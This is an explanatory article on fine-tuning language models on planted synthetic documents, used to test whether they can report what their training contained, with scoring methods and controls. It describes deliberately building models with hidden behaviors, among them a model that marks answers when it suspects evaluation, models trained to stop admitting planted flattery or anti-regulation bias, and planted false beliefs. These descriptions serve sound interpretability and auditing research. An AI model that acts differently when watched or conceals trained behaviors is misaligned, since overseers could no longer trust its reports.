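# Fine-tuning on planted documents to test whether models can report their training contents

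## Why researchers plant material before asking a model about its training

Fine-tuning on planted documents is an experimental method that tests whether a language model can report what its training data contained. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, and developers build one by training it on an enormous amount of existing text. Researchers take a finished model, train it a little further on facts, documents or examples of behavior that they made up, and then ask it about its training. Because they know exactly what they added, they can mark its answers right or wrong, which they mostly can't do without planted material.

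### Training leaves traces, not a record

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six models whose developers published the training data along with the weights, describes pretraining as the source of most of a model's knowledge and general command of language. Four of the six models were pretrained on 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material.

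Training on a newspaper article leaves only a slight change spread over a great many weights, and later updates add more changes. The weights are also too small to hold a complete copy of the training data. The K2-Horizon team released 21.6 terabytes of training data, while the weights of its 7-billion-parameter model take up 18 gigabytes, about a twelve-hundredth as much. A model can still reproduce some passages word for word, which researchers call memorization. But Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, caution that memorization does not mean a model "contains" its training data in the sense that anyone could retrieve an arbitrary piece of it.

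Models are even less likely to retain information about where a text came from. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word of an article, but it rewards keeping track of the newspaper only where the newspaper's name helps with the prediction, such as in a byline or on a page that quotes the article. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of what they know. It addresses this with additional training that first teaches the model to link a unique identifier to each document's content, then teaches it to cite. An ordinary model has not had this training. When asked whether a given article was in its training data, it has no list to check and generates a reply by the same process that generates all its other text. The reply may still draw on traces that the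 article left, but researchers need an experiment to find out whether it does.

Fine-tuning means further training of an already trained model on a much smaller, chosen set of texts. It generally adjusts the model's weights in the same way as the original training, and developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. For the open model family Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining text at 23.7 terabytes and the data for all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at 180 gigabytes, less than a hundredth as much.

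Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of added weights that researchers train instead of the full model and can attach or remove afterwards. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), for example, builds a collection of models from one shared base, each with its own adapter that gives it a known behavior. This is useful for studying what models report about their training, because removing the adapter restores the same model without the planted material.

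### Why an ordinary answer cannot be checked

Suppose a user pastes an old newspaper column into a chat and asks the model whether the column was in its training data, and the model answers yes. Checking that answer requires the training corpus, which for most commercial models only the developer has.

Disclosure has done little to change this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they reveal and found that training data is among the subjects on which they reveal least. California's AB 2013 now requires developers to publish documentation of their training data, but according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with general categories and named no specific datasets. The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring providers to publish a summary of their training content. According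 to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes the top 10% of the internet domains from which the provider scraped text. The summary could show the user that the newspaper's website was a source, but not whether this particular column was in the data. The Commission limited the detail to protect trade secrets.

A few developers publish all their training data, so a search can replace the guesswork, but the searcher must first decide what counts as the same text. The usual rule is to look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. If *n* is large, the search can miss a copy that differs by one comma every few lines, and if *n* is small, a stock phrase is enough to make an unrelated essay a "member" of the corpus. Liu and colleagues argue that no single value of *n* gives a satisfactory definition. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization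 From First Principles*, count near-duplicates as members because their content was in the training data, even if with small variations. They choose a measure of difference *d* and a tolerance *ε*, and call a sequence *s* a member if the training set holds some sequence *y* of the same length with *d*(*y*, *s*) ≤ *ε*. This is sensible, but somebody still has to pick the tolerance, and a thorough paraphrase will usually fall outside it even though it contains all the same facts.

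Nik Khah (2026) points out in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* that a sentence from a novel may occur in a web corpus once, fifty times, or ten thousand times. Membership is therefore better thought of as an amount of exposure than as a yes or a no, and the question "Was this in your training data?" leaves that amount out.

The worst difficulty is that a model can correctly say a text was in its training data and still give the user no new information. A model asked whether its training data included the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* should say yes, but so should a person who has never seen the corpus and knows that such corpora come largely from the web, where the sentence is everywhere. Style can support the same guess about an obscure text, because a passage that reads like an encyclopedia entry probably came from a source that developers collect. The problem also affects researchers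 who lack the corpus and instead sort texts into "in" and "out" by publication date or source. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) note in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* that the two groups may then also differ in topic and writing style, so a test can tell them apart by those features without detecting membership.

When a model is asked whether a text was in its training data, a "no" is hardly easier to use than a "yes." Cooper and colleagues stress that failing to extract a text from a model is not evidence that the text was absent from training, since models do not memorize everything and no single method extracts everything they did memorize. The same caution has to apply to asking the model.

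### Planting a known answer

Researchers can avoid these problems by adding a text that could not have been in the training data before. For example, they might invent a town called Quellmouth and write an article from its fictional newspaper, the *Quellmouth Courier*, reporting that the town's only road bridge collapsed in November 1974. They also write a guidebook entry and some council minutes about Quellmouth, neither of which mentions the collapse, and fine-tune a model on the whole set. They then know that the article was in the training data, which the user with the newspaper column could not check about their own text. They also know how many copies were included, and the model can't base a guess on the town's fame because it has none.

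To account for style, researchers need a matched control, an item like the planted one in every respect except that it stayed out of training. For the Quellmouth article, the control might be an article of similar length and style about a bridge collapse in another invented town, Dunmarrow. Researchers can flip a coin to decide which article goes into training, as Banaei and colleagues did with their matched pairs of documents. If the model claims to have trained on both articles, its claim about Quellmouth is very weak evidence that it can report its training contents. It may be responding to the genre or to a hint in the question, or fine-tuning may have made it generally inclined to say yes to questions about training. Researchers therefore measure both how often a model reports material that was in training and how often it reports material that was not (the false-alarm rate).

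Planting text also gives a workable meaning to the claim that a report *depends* on training content. The report depends on the *Courier* article if leaving out only that article would have changed the report. Researchers can test this for planted text by running one more round of fine-tuning, but nobody can test it for natural text in a closed corpus.

Researchers planted known text in training data before they used the method to question models. Banaei and colleagues list several earlier forms, including "canaries" and "copyright traps", all planted so that researchers could be certain the text was in the training data. Doing this during pretraining is expensive because, as Nik Khah observes, it requires a pretraining run. Fine-tuning is far cheaper, and a common version, synthetic document fine-tuning, uses many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true.

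Researchers also need to check that invented material is new. Nik Khah made supposedly unseen sentences by changing a word or two in famous lines, then searched for the results and found that some were variants people had written. A made-up bridge disaster can likewise happen to match a real one. An easy safeguard is to ask the model the questions before fine-tuning. If it already gives the right year, the item is unusable.

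### Four levels of report

A training-content report is a model's statement, in words, about what its training data contained. People use "the model knows what it was trained on" to mean several different things, only some of which are reports in this sense. It helps to separate four levels, which the Quellmouth article can illustrate.

The lowest is *use*, in which the planted material affects an answer but the model doesn't report it. For example, a researcher asks how long an ambulance would need to get from Quellmouth's market square to a farm just across the river. The model estimates fifty minutes, while the same model without the planted article estimates ten. This difference is the evidence that the bridge collapse described in the article affected the estimate, by requiring a long detour, even though the answer never mentions a bridge.

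The next level is *statement*. When asked what happened to the Quellmouth road bridge, the model replies that it collapsed in November 1974. The wording of the question matters a good deal at this level. "What happened to the bridge?" suggests a disaster, so a model with no planted material might well guess a collapse, but it would be much less likely to guess the month and year.

At the level of *attribution*, a model asked where it got this information answers that the collapse was in its training data. This is a claim about the history of the answer rather than about the bridge. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, use the term "source report" for a claim about how an answer was produced. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris" because a document in the prompt supplied it or because training did, and the output is the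 same in both cases. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) names the case in which a supplied document and the model's stored knowledge agree, so that nobody can determine the source from the output. It adds that a text must be in the training data for an answer to be credited to it, but that its presence there is not sufficient.

A model can also name the right source by elimination. If the prompt contains nothing about Quellmouth, "from my training data" is almost the only sensible answer. The answer becomes informative when another source is also plausible. For instance, the researcher could put a clipping about Dunmarrow in the prompt and check whether the model attributes each collapse to the right source.

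*Identification*, the most demanding level, requires the model to name the particular text, source or training stage. For example, it might trace its information about the collapse to a *Quellmouth Courier* article rather than the guidebook or the council minutes, or to fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Khalifa and colleagues call the pretraining version intrinsic source citation, in which a model has to cite the document that supports its answer.

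Success at one level does not imply success at the next. A model may lengthen the ambulance's journey but answer that it has no information when asked about the bridge. It may give the correct date but attribute it to a general impression, as people often remember a fact after forgetting who told them. Or it may attribute the date to its training but name the wrong document.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the levels below it. A researcher who asks "Did you train on the *Quellmouth Courier* article about the bridge?" has already identified the article, so a model inclined to agree will seem to reach the top level even if it can't give the year. Another model might describe the collapse perfectly and still send the ambulance across the missing bridge. An experiment that tests one level therefore doesn't show whether the model would succeed at the others.

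### Asking the model and measuring it from outside

There is another way to investigate whether a text was in the training data, and it involves no question to the model at all. Membership inference runs the text through the model and computes a statistic from the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. The simplest such statistic is the loss, which for a text *x* of *n* tokens is

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

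Each term is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it was trained on, so a low loss suggests that *x* may have been one of them. The investigator sets a threshold and classifies every text with a loss below it as a member of the training set. More refined versions compare the loss with that of a second model trained without the text, because some sentences are easy for any model to predict.

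Outsiders can compute a model's loss on a text only if they have the text and access to the token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. A verbal report requires neither. A model's answer to an open question, such as what its fine-tuning documents were about, might also reveal something the questioner would not have thought to look for, which is much of the reason for interest in such reports. However, the phrasing of the question or a habit of agreeing can influence the answer, whereas computing the loss involves no question.

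Both methods can wrongly indicate that a model was trained on a text when the text merely resembles its training data. Banaei and colleagues warn that training on related documents can lower the loss on a text that was never in the data, and a familiar style can likewise prompt a mistaken yes. Getting the model to recite a text can also mislead. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly test in which a model is told to repeat a passage, which it will do whether the passage is training text or brand new. Only a comparison with text known to be absent from the training data shows that the test is worthless.

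The losses and the model's answers can also conflict for the same planted article. If fine-tuning has sharply lowered the loss on the *Courier* article but not on the matching Dunmarrow article, and the model still answers no when asked whether it knows of Quellmouth, then the *Courier* article affected the model in a way that its answers to direct questions don't reflect. If the model confidently answers yes but the losses on the two articles are equal, the result is harder to interpret. The article's effect may have been too weak to show up in the loss, or the model may have guessed.

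## How planted facts, documents and behaviors are made and put in

A single article about the Quellmouth bridge would probably change a large model too little to detect by questioning it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on varying numbers of documents that all supported one invented claim. The models typically began to answer in line with the claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. That is too many to write by hand, so researchers have another language model write them. Their instructions to that model depend on whether they want to plant a claim, a collection of separate events, or a way of behaving.

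### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) described the recipe for synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) that later studies have adapted, in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They wanted to change what a model treats as true. Their invented claims included that cakes should be baked at 450°F and that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law.

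The recipe begins with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. For Quellmouth, it might explain where the bridge stood, why it failed and how people crossed the river afterwards. The researchers draw a short list of key facts from this description. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, proposes specific documents of each type, and then writes them.

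In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that would put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test. Their universe context describes a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models do exactly this, and they drew 11 key facts from it. For each fact, GPT-4.1 listed 75 document types, such as a blog post or an academic paper, and proposed 40 ideas for each type, giving 33,000 ideas in total. It then wrote a random number of documents for each idea, from one to ten. For each document, it wrote a brief plan and then the text in a separate marked block. The team kept only the contents of that block and discarded any output in which it was missing or empty. This left 164,470 documents, about five per idea, with roughly 90 million tokens in total.

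That filter catches only failed outputs. Wang and colleagues added a revision step, in which a language model criticizes and rewrites every draft, and first reported that it greatly strengthened the planted belief. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, the benefit of revision was more modest. Slocum and colleagues then had a model revise poor documents to meet different aims and found that agreement with the universe context and direct support for the claim mattered much more than realism. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, by researchers at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, recommends generating about five documents, reading them, correcting the universe description and repeating until the results are good. It also suggests having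 a language model grade the finished set.

Training on the documents works like pretraining, with no question or instruction attached. Donnelly and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter of rank 64 on top of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. In the usual formulation, an adapter changes a weight matrix *W* to

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is the rank. Training adjusts only *B* and *A*. Donnelly and colleagues set the scaling constant *α* to 128. For a square matrix with 5,000 rows, a rank-64 adapter has 640,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 25 million in the matrix. The team trained for one epoch (one pass through the documents), four documents at a time, and then merged the adapter into the model.

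Slocum and colleagues found that a much smaller adapter can also learn a planted claim if it is trained for longer. A rank-1 adapter did far worse than a rank-64 adapter after one epoch on 40,000 documents but performed strongly after ten. Generating the 40,000 documents, of about 500 tokens each, cost roughly $80 per claim, or $16 with a cheaper model. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents worked about as well as the same quantity of real ones for teaching a model true news from after its original training.

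### Invented events with withheld counterparts

It is hard to compare many planted items with many that stayed out of training if each claim needs tens of thousands of documents. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) suits this purpose better, with a dataset of 100 invented events. Unlike a false law of gravity, these events don't contradict any well-known truth. GPT-4o wrote a short premise for each event from a given year and some random words, with instructions to avoid science fiction. It then expanded each premise into a "fictsheet", a structured list of people, places, dates, events and reasons. From each fictsheet it wrote 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts.

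GPT-4o also wrote five questions for each of the 1,500 documents. It then tried to answer each question twice, once with the document and once without it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept only the questions that it failed without the document, which excluded those that a capable model can answer from general knowledge or from hints in the wording. After they removed duplicates, 3,036 of the 7,500 questions remained.

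The dataset comes with several ways to divide the documents. Researchers can withhold all the documents on a third of the events, which then serve as matched controls, like the Dunmarrow article. They can instead withhold some of the documents about every event, so that the model trains on differently worded accounts of the same events. They can also withhold all the documents in one style, such as news articles.

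Kirchenbauer and colleagues mixed fictional planted documents with ordinary web text, so that 5% of the training examples were fictional. They had also tried 50% and 100%, but the models then appeared simply to memorize the wording, and at no observable point did they also get better at predicting withheld documents.

### Behavior examples made under a hidden instruction

A researcher can plant a behavior by demonstrating it without describing it. Suppose the researcher secretly instructs a model to recommend Quellmouth whenever a user mentions travel, and records its replies to thousands of users. The researcher then deletes the instruction and fine-tunes a model on the remaining conversations. This model learns to make the recommendations without the instruction, so the habit ends up in its weights. The training data contain many recommendations of Quellmouth but no statement that the model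 recommends it, so if the model later describes its habit, it can't be repeating a description from those data.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviors, including flattery and opposition to AI regulation, both by demonstration and by SDF. For the demonstrations, they prompted a version of Claude to play a fictitious model called PRISM-4 that had the behavior. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 3,000 of the resulting conversations and 3,000 ordinary ones, which helped keep its behavior normal elsewhere. They computed the loss only on the assistant's messages, so the model learned to produce the replies and not the users' questions. For the SDF versions, they generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 displayed the behavior.

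Models trained on documents and models trained on demonstrations both often admitted to the behavior when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them further to stop this. Even after this, the models trained on documents confessed more readily than those trained on demonstrations. This may be because the documents contain a description for the model to repeat, but there were also far more documents than demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of describing the behavior.

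### Checking that the model learned the material

A model may fail to report planted material because it never learned it. Researchers therefore need evidence of learning that doesn't depend on the model's account of its training.

One check is to track the loss on the planted documents and on similar documents withheld from training (the validation loss). In the FictionalQA experiments, the training loss fell steadily, while the validation loss fell and then rose as the models moved from learning patterns the documents shared to memorizing particular texts. The validation loss reached a lower minimum when the training set included other documents about the same events than when it included none. The difference was small, which suggests that much of the early improvement came from learning the style and general character of the fiction.

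Exact completion is a stricter check. Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave the model a planted document without its last 50 tokens and counted a success only if it produced those tokens exactly. The success rate rose with repeated passes through the training documents. On withheld documents, it was near zero before and throughout training. A model therefore could not guess the endings from the genre, and one that completed a document exactly had almost certainly trained on it.

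However, a model can memorize a text without being able to use the facts in it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on the fictsheets, which are bare lists of facts, instead of the finished documents. The fictsheets were the easiest material to memorize, and the training loss fell almost to zero, but the models improved less on questions about the events than after any other kind of training.

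Questions about the planted facts test this ability directly, and here the withheld events turned out to be essential. Llama 3.1 8B answered four-option questions before and after training on two-thirds of the events, with the following results:

| Questions about | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Events in the training data | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Withheld events | 30.5% | 43.4% |

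The model improved by 13.4 percentage points on events it had read about and by 12.9 points on events withheld from training. Training on web text alone gave no such improvement, so the fiction caused the gain, but hardly any of it can be attributed to knowledge of particular events. Without the withheld events, a researcher could easily have mistaken the whole gain for learned facts.

The wrong options may be part of the explanation, because a model can raise its score by learning to avoid a silly option without knowing anything about the event. Kirchenbauer and colleagues took the wrong options from the answers to other questions. "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in nearly a third of the questions, often where it made little sense, and the untrained model frequently preferred it. In both groups, the model had chosen that phrase before training in more than a quarter of the questions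 that it newly got right.

Wang and colleagues used several kinds of questions because a model may pass one and fail another. They asked about details of the invented claim, asked the model to choose between the claim and the truth, and posed open questions whose answers a language model graded. They also showed the model full descriptions of both versions of the world and asked which was more likely to be real. A model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve a physics problem but rejected it when it saw both descriptions. How deeply a model believes a claim is separate from whether it learned that the claim was in its training data, so a model could in principle report a claim that it rejects.

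For a planted behavior, the natural check is whether the model now behaves that way. Donnelly and colleagues' original model produced the section sign in under 1% of its answers on every test set. After SDF and a further stage of training, the model produced the sign in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, when the prompt identified it as an X100 model. When the prompt added that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell to 0.1%. The model could also describe the rule, but the documents had explained it at length, so this is evidence of recall and not of the model observing its own behavior.

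### How the recipe affects later reports

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions about the claim as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on tasks where the claim was only indirectly relevant.

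Neither approach works well for testing whether a model can identify a particular document. If 40,000 documents support the same claim, leaving out one of them would hardly change what the model reports. This is why the Quellmouth guidebook and council minutes don't mention the bridge collapse.

Repeating documents can partly replace writing more distinct ones. With the amount of training fixed, Slocum and colleagues could use far fewer distinct documents without weakening the model's agreement with the more plausible claims, but agreement with implausible ones fell. For the claim that human reviewers always skip code marked with an "ignore" comment, agreement fell from 80% to 50% when 2,000 documents, each repeated many times, replaced the full set of 40,000. The Apollo researchers, working with a fixed total of about 20.5 million tokens, often got the best recall from three passes through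 a smaller set. Repetition also encourages verbatim memorization, which is a drawback for studying self-reports because a model can recite a planted article without attributing it to training.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data can make models less likely to reveal what was planted. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on something false and asked them to identify it. On some topics, models trained only on the synthetic documents could do so. For example, a model trained on a falsely glowing account of the drug Relyvrio brought up the drug in its answer. Such answers became less common when Slocum and colleagues added an equal number of web documents, and almost disappeared when they also put a fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document and excluded the tag from the loss. The model then learned to produce the planted topic after the tag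 and ordinary text without it. It still held the planted belief about as strongly, but rarely raised the subject unprompted.

The models may not have been reporting on their training in any strong sense. When Slocum and colleagues asked the same models to identify something *true* they had recently learned, the models named the planted topic about as often. Models trained without the web text and the tag also brought it up in reply to distantly related questions. Slocum and colleagues concluded that the topic had become unusually salient, so it tended to come up whatever the question. Narrow fine-tuning commonly has this effect, so a model's answer naming the planted topic when asked about its training is informative only if the model names the topic more often than when asked other open questions.

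The choice of recipe can therefore determine the result of a self-report experiment. A researcher who uses the tag and gets no report can't conclude that the model has nothing to report. Slocum and colleagues found that models identified the planted claim more accurately over a four-turn conversation with a second model that did not know the topic. Researchers who leave out the tag can make the opposite mistake. Donnelly and colleagues left it out because they wanted the behavior to appear across many kinds of prompt. The Apollo researchers also dropped it, along with the web text in some experiments, because their models could recall planted facts when questioned but ignored them while carrying out tasks.

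The training text can also give away the answer by accident. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs was an effective way to reveal the planted claim. Words expressing surprise were much more common in the training documents than in web text, because the model that wrote them repeatedly described the claim as unexpected. The fine-tuned model had probably learned to associate the claim with surprise. An experimenter who didn't check the documents might have concluded that the model had noticed that one of its beliefs was odd.

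The Apollo researchers found that the name "Sarah Chen" occurred 439,000 times in their synthetic data, so they listed names and phrases to avoid and supplied random names. If a model trained on such data mentioned Sarah Chen when asked about its training, it would be correct about something nobody meant to plant. But language models tend to favor the same stock names, so a model not trained on this data might give the same answer. The original model is a better comparison here than a model trained on another claim from the same pipeline, because the second model's training data would also include Sarah Chen.

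The Apollo researchers sometimes placed a task's prompt at the start of each training document so that the planted facts would come up during that task. For some models, this was their most effective method. It would invalidate a self-report experiment, because training would have taught the model to follow the question with the planted material.

Hidden instructions can also leak, since a model told to recommend Quellmouth may mention the instruction in a reply. Donnelly and colleagues had a similar problem in the second stage of their training. Their model reasoned at length about whether it was being tested and whether to print the section sign, so they had another model edit out those passages before using the outputs as training examples.

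A cross-reference between documents can spoil a test of whether a model knows its sources. If the Quellmouth guidebook contains the phrase "as the *Courier* reported in 1974", a model can name the *Courier* by repeating the guidebook, even if it has retained nothing about which document it learned of the collapse from. Researchers can catch many of these leaks by searching the finished documents for the answers they are testing for before training.

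## How an answer is scored against the known training set

Suppose a researcher has planted the *Courier* article, and the model answers yes when asked whether its training data included an article about the Quellmouth bridge. The answer is correct, but the model might have given it anyway. To find out, the researcher has to compare models with different training sets. A report *tracks* training if, with the question held fixed, the answer changes to match when the training set changes. For a document *x*, a yes-or-no question *q* about it, and a set *D* of other training documents, this means that

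$$P(\text{yes} \mid q,\ D + x) > P(\text{yes} \mid q,\ D),$$

where each side is the probability of a yes from a model fine-tuned on that set. The definition uses probabilities because models usually choose their words partly at random, and because two training runs on the same documents can produce slightly different models.

Both sides refer to fine-tuned models, so if fine-tuning on anything makes a model say yes more often, both probabilities rise together and the answer doesn't track *x*. The definition doesn't specify a mechanism. A model might say yes only because the collapse comes up easily when it processes the question, and this would still count as tracking if the article caused that ease.

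### Hits, false alarms and precision

Retraining a model once per document takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually plant many documents, withhold many matched ones, and ask the same question about each. The hit rate *H* is the share of planted documents for which the model answers yes, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the same share among the withheld ones. For an open question, the correct reply "November 1974" counts as a hit if the model was trained on the article and as a false alarm if it was not.

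In an invented example with 200 planted and 200 withheld documents, the model answers yes for 150 of the planted ones and 130 of the withheld ones, so *H* = 0.75 and *F* = 0.65. The difference *H* − *F* is only 0.10, although the hit rate looks respectable on its own. If the documents count as independent trials, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero.

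*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the hit rate alone would have been useless. The researchers asked models whether removing a hint from a prompt would have changed their answer. Before any training on such questions, the small open model Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time, with hit and false-alarm rates of 0.99 on multiple-choice questions. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B tended to answer no, and when the hint was a user's opinion, both of its rates were 0.00.

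A measure called *d*-prime separates a habit of this kind from the ability to tell the two groups apart. It comes from signal detection theory, which treats each question as producing some amount of evidence and assumes that the model says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence for planted and withheld documents forms two bell curves of equal width, and *d*-prime is the distance between their centers in standard deviations:

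$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A model that becomes readier to say yes has a lower threshold, which raises *H* and *F* but leaves *d*-prime alone. In the example, *d*-prime is 0.674 − 0.385, or about 0.29. The two curves overlap by almost 90%, and a randomly chosen planted document would produce more evidence than a randomly chosen withheld one only about 58% of the time.

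Anyone who wants to act on a yes also needs its precision, the share of yes answers that are correct. Precision depends on the proportion *π* of the texts asked about that were in training:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}.$$

In the invented test, half the texts were in training and precision is 150 out of 280, or 54%. In real use, the share of texts that were in training could be far lower. If a user asks about 10,000 texts and only 1% of them were in training, the same model answers yes for 75 of the 100 trained texts and 6,435 of the 9,900 others, so about 1.2% of its yes answers are correct. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) makes the same objection to tests that measure a model from outside, because published results often left out the false-alarm rate even though most real candidates were never in training.

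Two models with the same difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate can also be unequally useful. A second invented model that says yes to only 30 planted and 10 withheld documents also has a difference of 0.10, but its *d*-prime is 0.61, and if 1% of the documents it is asked about were in the training set, only about 2.9% of its yes answers are right. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends reporting the hit rate at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%, instead of average accuracy. Measuring a rate that low requires many withheld documents, because even a model with no false alarms in 200 tries could have a true rate as high as 1.5%. At that rate, a model with a hit rate of 0.75 would still be wrong in two-thirds of its yes answers in the 1% case.

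### Swapping the two halves

The difference of 0.10 might have nothing to do with training. The planted documents might just sound more like things a model would have read. Closely matching the withheld documents to the planted ones helps rule this out, and it can also reveal errors that dissimilar controls would miss. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that outside tests often misclassify a withheld item as trained if it closely resembles a trained one.

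*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) recommends choosing the planted item at random from a set of candidates. The other candidates then provide a baseline, since each was equally likely to be chosen. If a researcher plants one article out of 100 and the model's answers don't depend on which article was planted, that article has a 1% chance of getting the strongest yes.

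With two halves of 200 documents, the researcher can go further and train a second model on the half withheld from the first. Both models then answer all 400 questions. These are the possible results, again with invented numbers:

| Model | Yes to half A | Yes to half B |
|---|---:|---:|
| First model, trained on A | 150 | 130 |
| Second model, trained on B, if answers track training | 130 | 150 |
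| Second model, trained on B, if A merely sounds more familiar | 150 | 130 |

In the last case, the second model's difference is −0.10, and the average over the two models is zero. If the second model instead says yes to 140 documents in each half, its difference is zero and the average is 0.05, so training accounts for half of the original difference and the documents account for the other half.

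The average works because it can be rearranged into a comparison of each document with itself. If *A*₁ is the first model's yes rate on half A, and so on, then

$$\frac{(A_1 - B_1) + (B_2 - A_2)}{2} = \frac{(A_1 - A_2) + (B_2 - B_1)}{2}.$$

On the right, each half appears once with training and once without, so whatever else makes a document sound familiar cancels out. A general tendency to say yes also cancels, even if it is stronger in one model. Chance differences between the two training runs remain, and repeating the exercise with new random halves would measure them.

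### Controls for other explanations

Testing the model before fine-tuning shows what it can answer from earlier knowledge or from hints in the question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a good use of this control by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people. Each person's choices depended on five attributes of the options, such as condos, with weights that the experimenters drew at random and never stated. The fine-tuned models' reports of the weights correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models' reports, so common sense about what people want could not explain the result.

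However, any fine-tuning can change how a model answers, and the original model has had none. A sibling model fine-tuned on different material of the same kind and quantity controls for this. It has the same changes in style and in tendency to agree, and it may have learned what invented news stories tend to contain, as the FictionalQA models apparently did. The second model in the swapped design is such a sibling.

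Shuffling names tests whether a model has connected a particular fact with a particular subject. Suppose the documents describe disasters in 20 invented towns, and the model tends to answer "a bridge collapse in the 1970s" for any town, which will sometimes be right. The researcher can mark the same answers again after randomly reassigning the towns' names in the answer key. If the score stays the same, the model has learned what the documents are generally like but not what happened where. Researchers have also used this baseline for cities that the training documents never name. Another version requires more training: the researcher shuffles the names in a sibling model's training documents, and the sibling's answers should then follow the new pairing. This version also controls for names that hint at an answer, as "Quellmouth" might suggest a river and hence a bridge.

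Researchers need a separate control for question wording because it can bias the answer. "You were trained on an article about Quellmouth, weren't you?" leads the model toward yes, and "You haven't read anything about Quellmouth, have you?" leads it toward no, while "What were your fine-tuning documents about?" suggests neither answer. Researchers can compute hits and false alarms separately for each wording. If the model appears to know about the article only when the question mentions it, it is more likely to be agreeing with the questioner than reporting its training.

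Background text can affect a model's answer as much as the question does. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "truth" while the model processed an opening exchange, removed it, and then asked whether a concept had been injected. Including a document arguing that language models can introspect raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's hit rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. The same document pushed Llama-3.3-70B's false alarms to 97%. A test using one wording and one model could therefore have suggested either that models can detect an injected concept or that they can't.

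### False premises, including false premises about fine-tuning

A false-premise question presupposes something that was not in training, such as "In what year did the *Quellmouth Courier* report the library fire?" when no document mentions a fire. If the model supplies a year, the researcher counts the answer as a false alarm. Even introspection adapters, which researchers train to make models describe their planted behaviors, sometimes report behaviors that nobody planted. The test also needs questions of the same form with true premises, such as one about the year of the bridge collapse, because otherwise a model that rejects every premise would get a perfect score.

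A question can also have a false premise about what the researcher did to the model. In one set of "incorrect target" prompts, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights to make a concept more prominent, when they had only added a steering vector. They then asked, "Do you detect finetuning to favour some concept in your previous message?"

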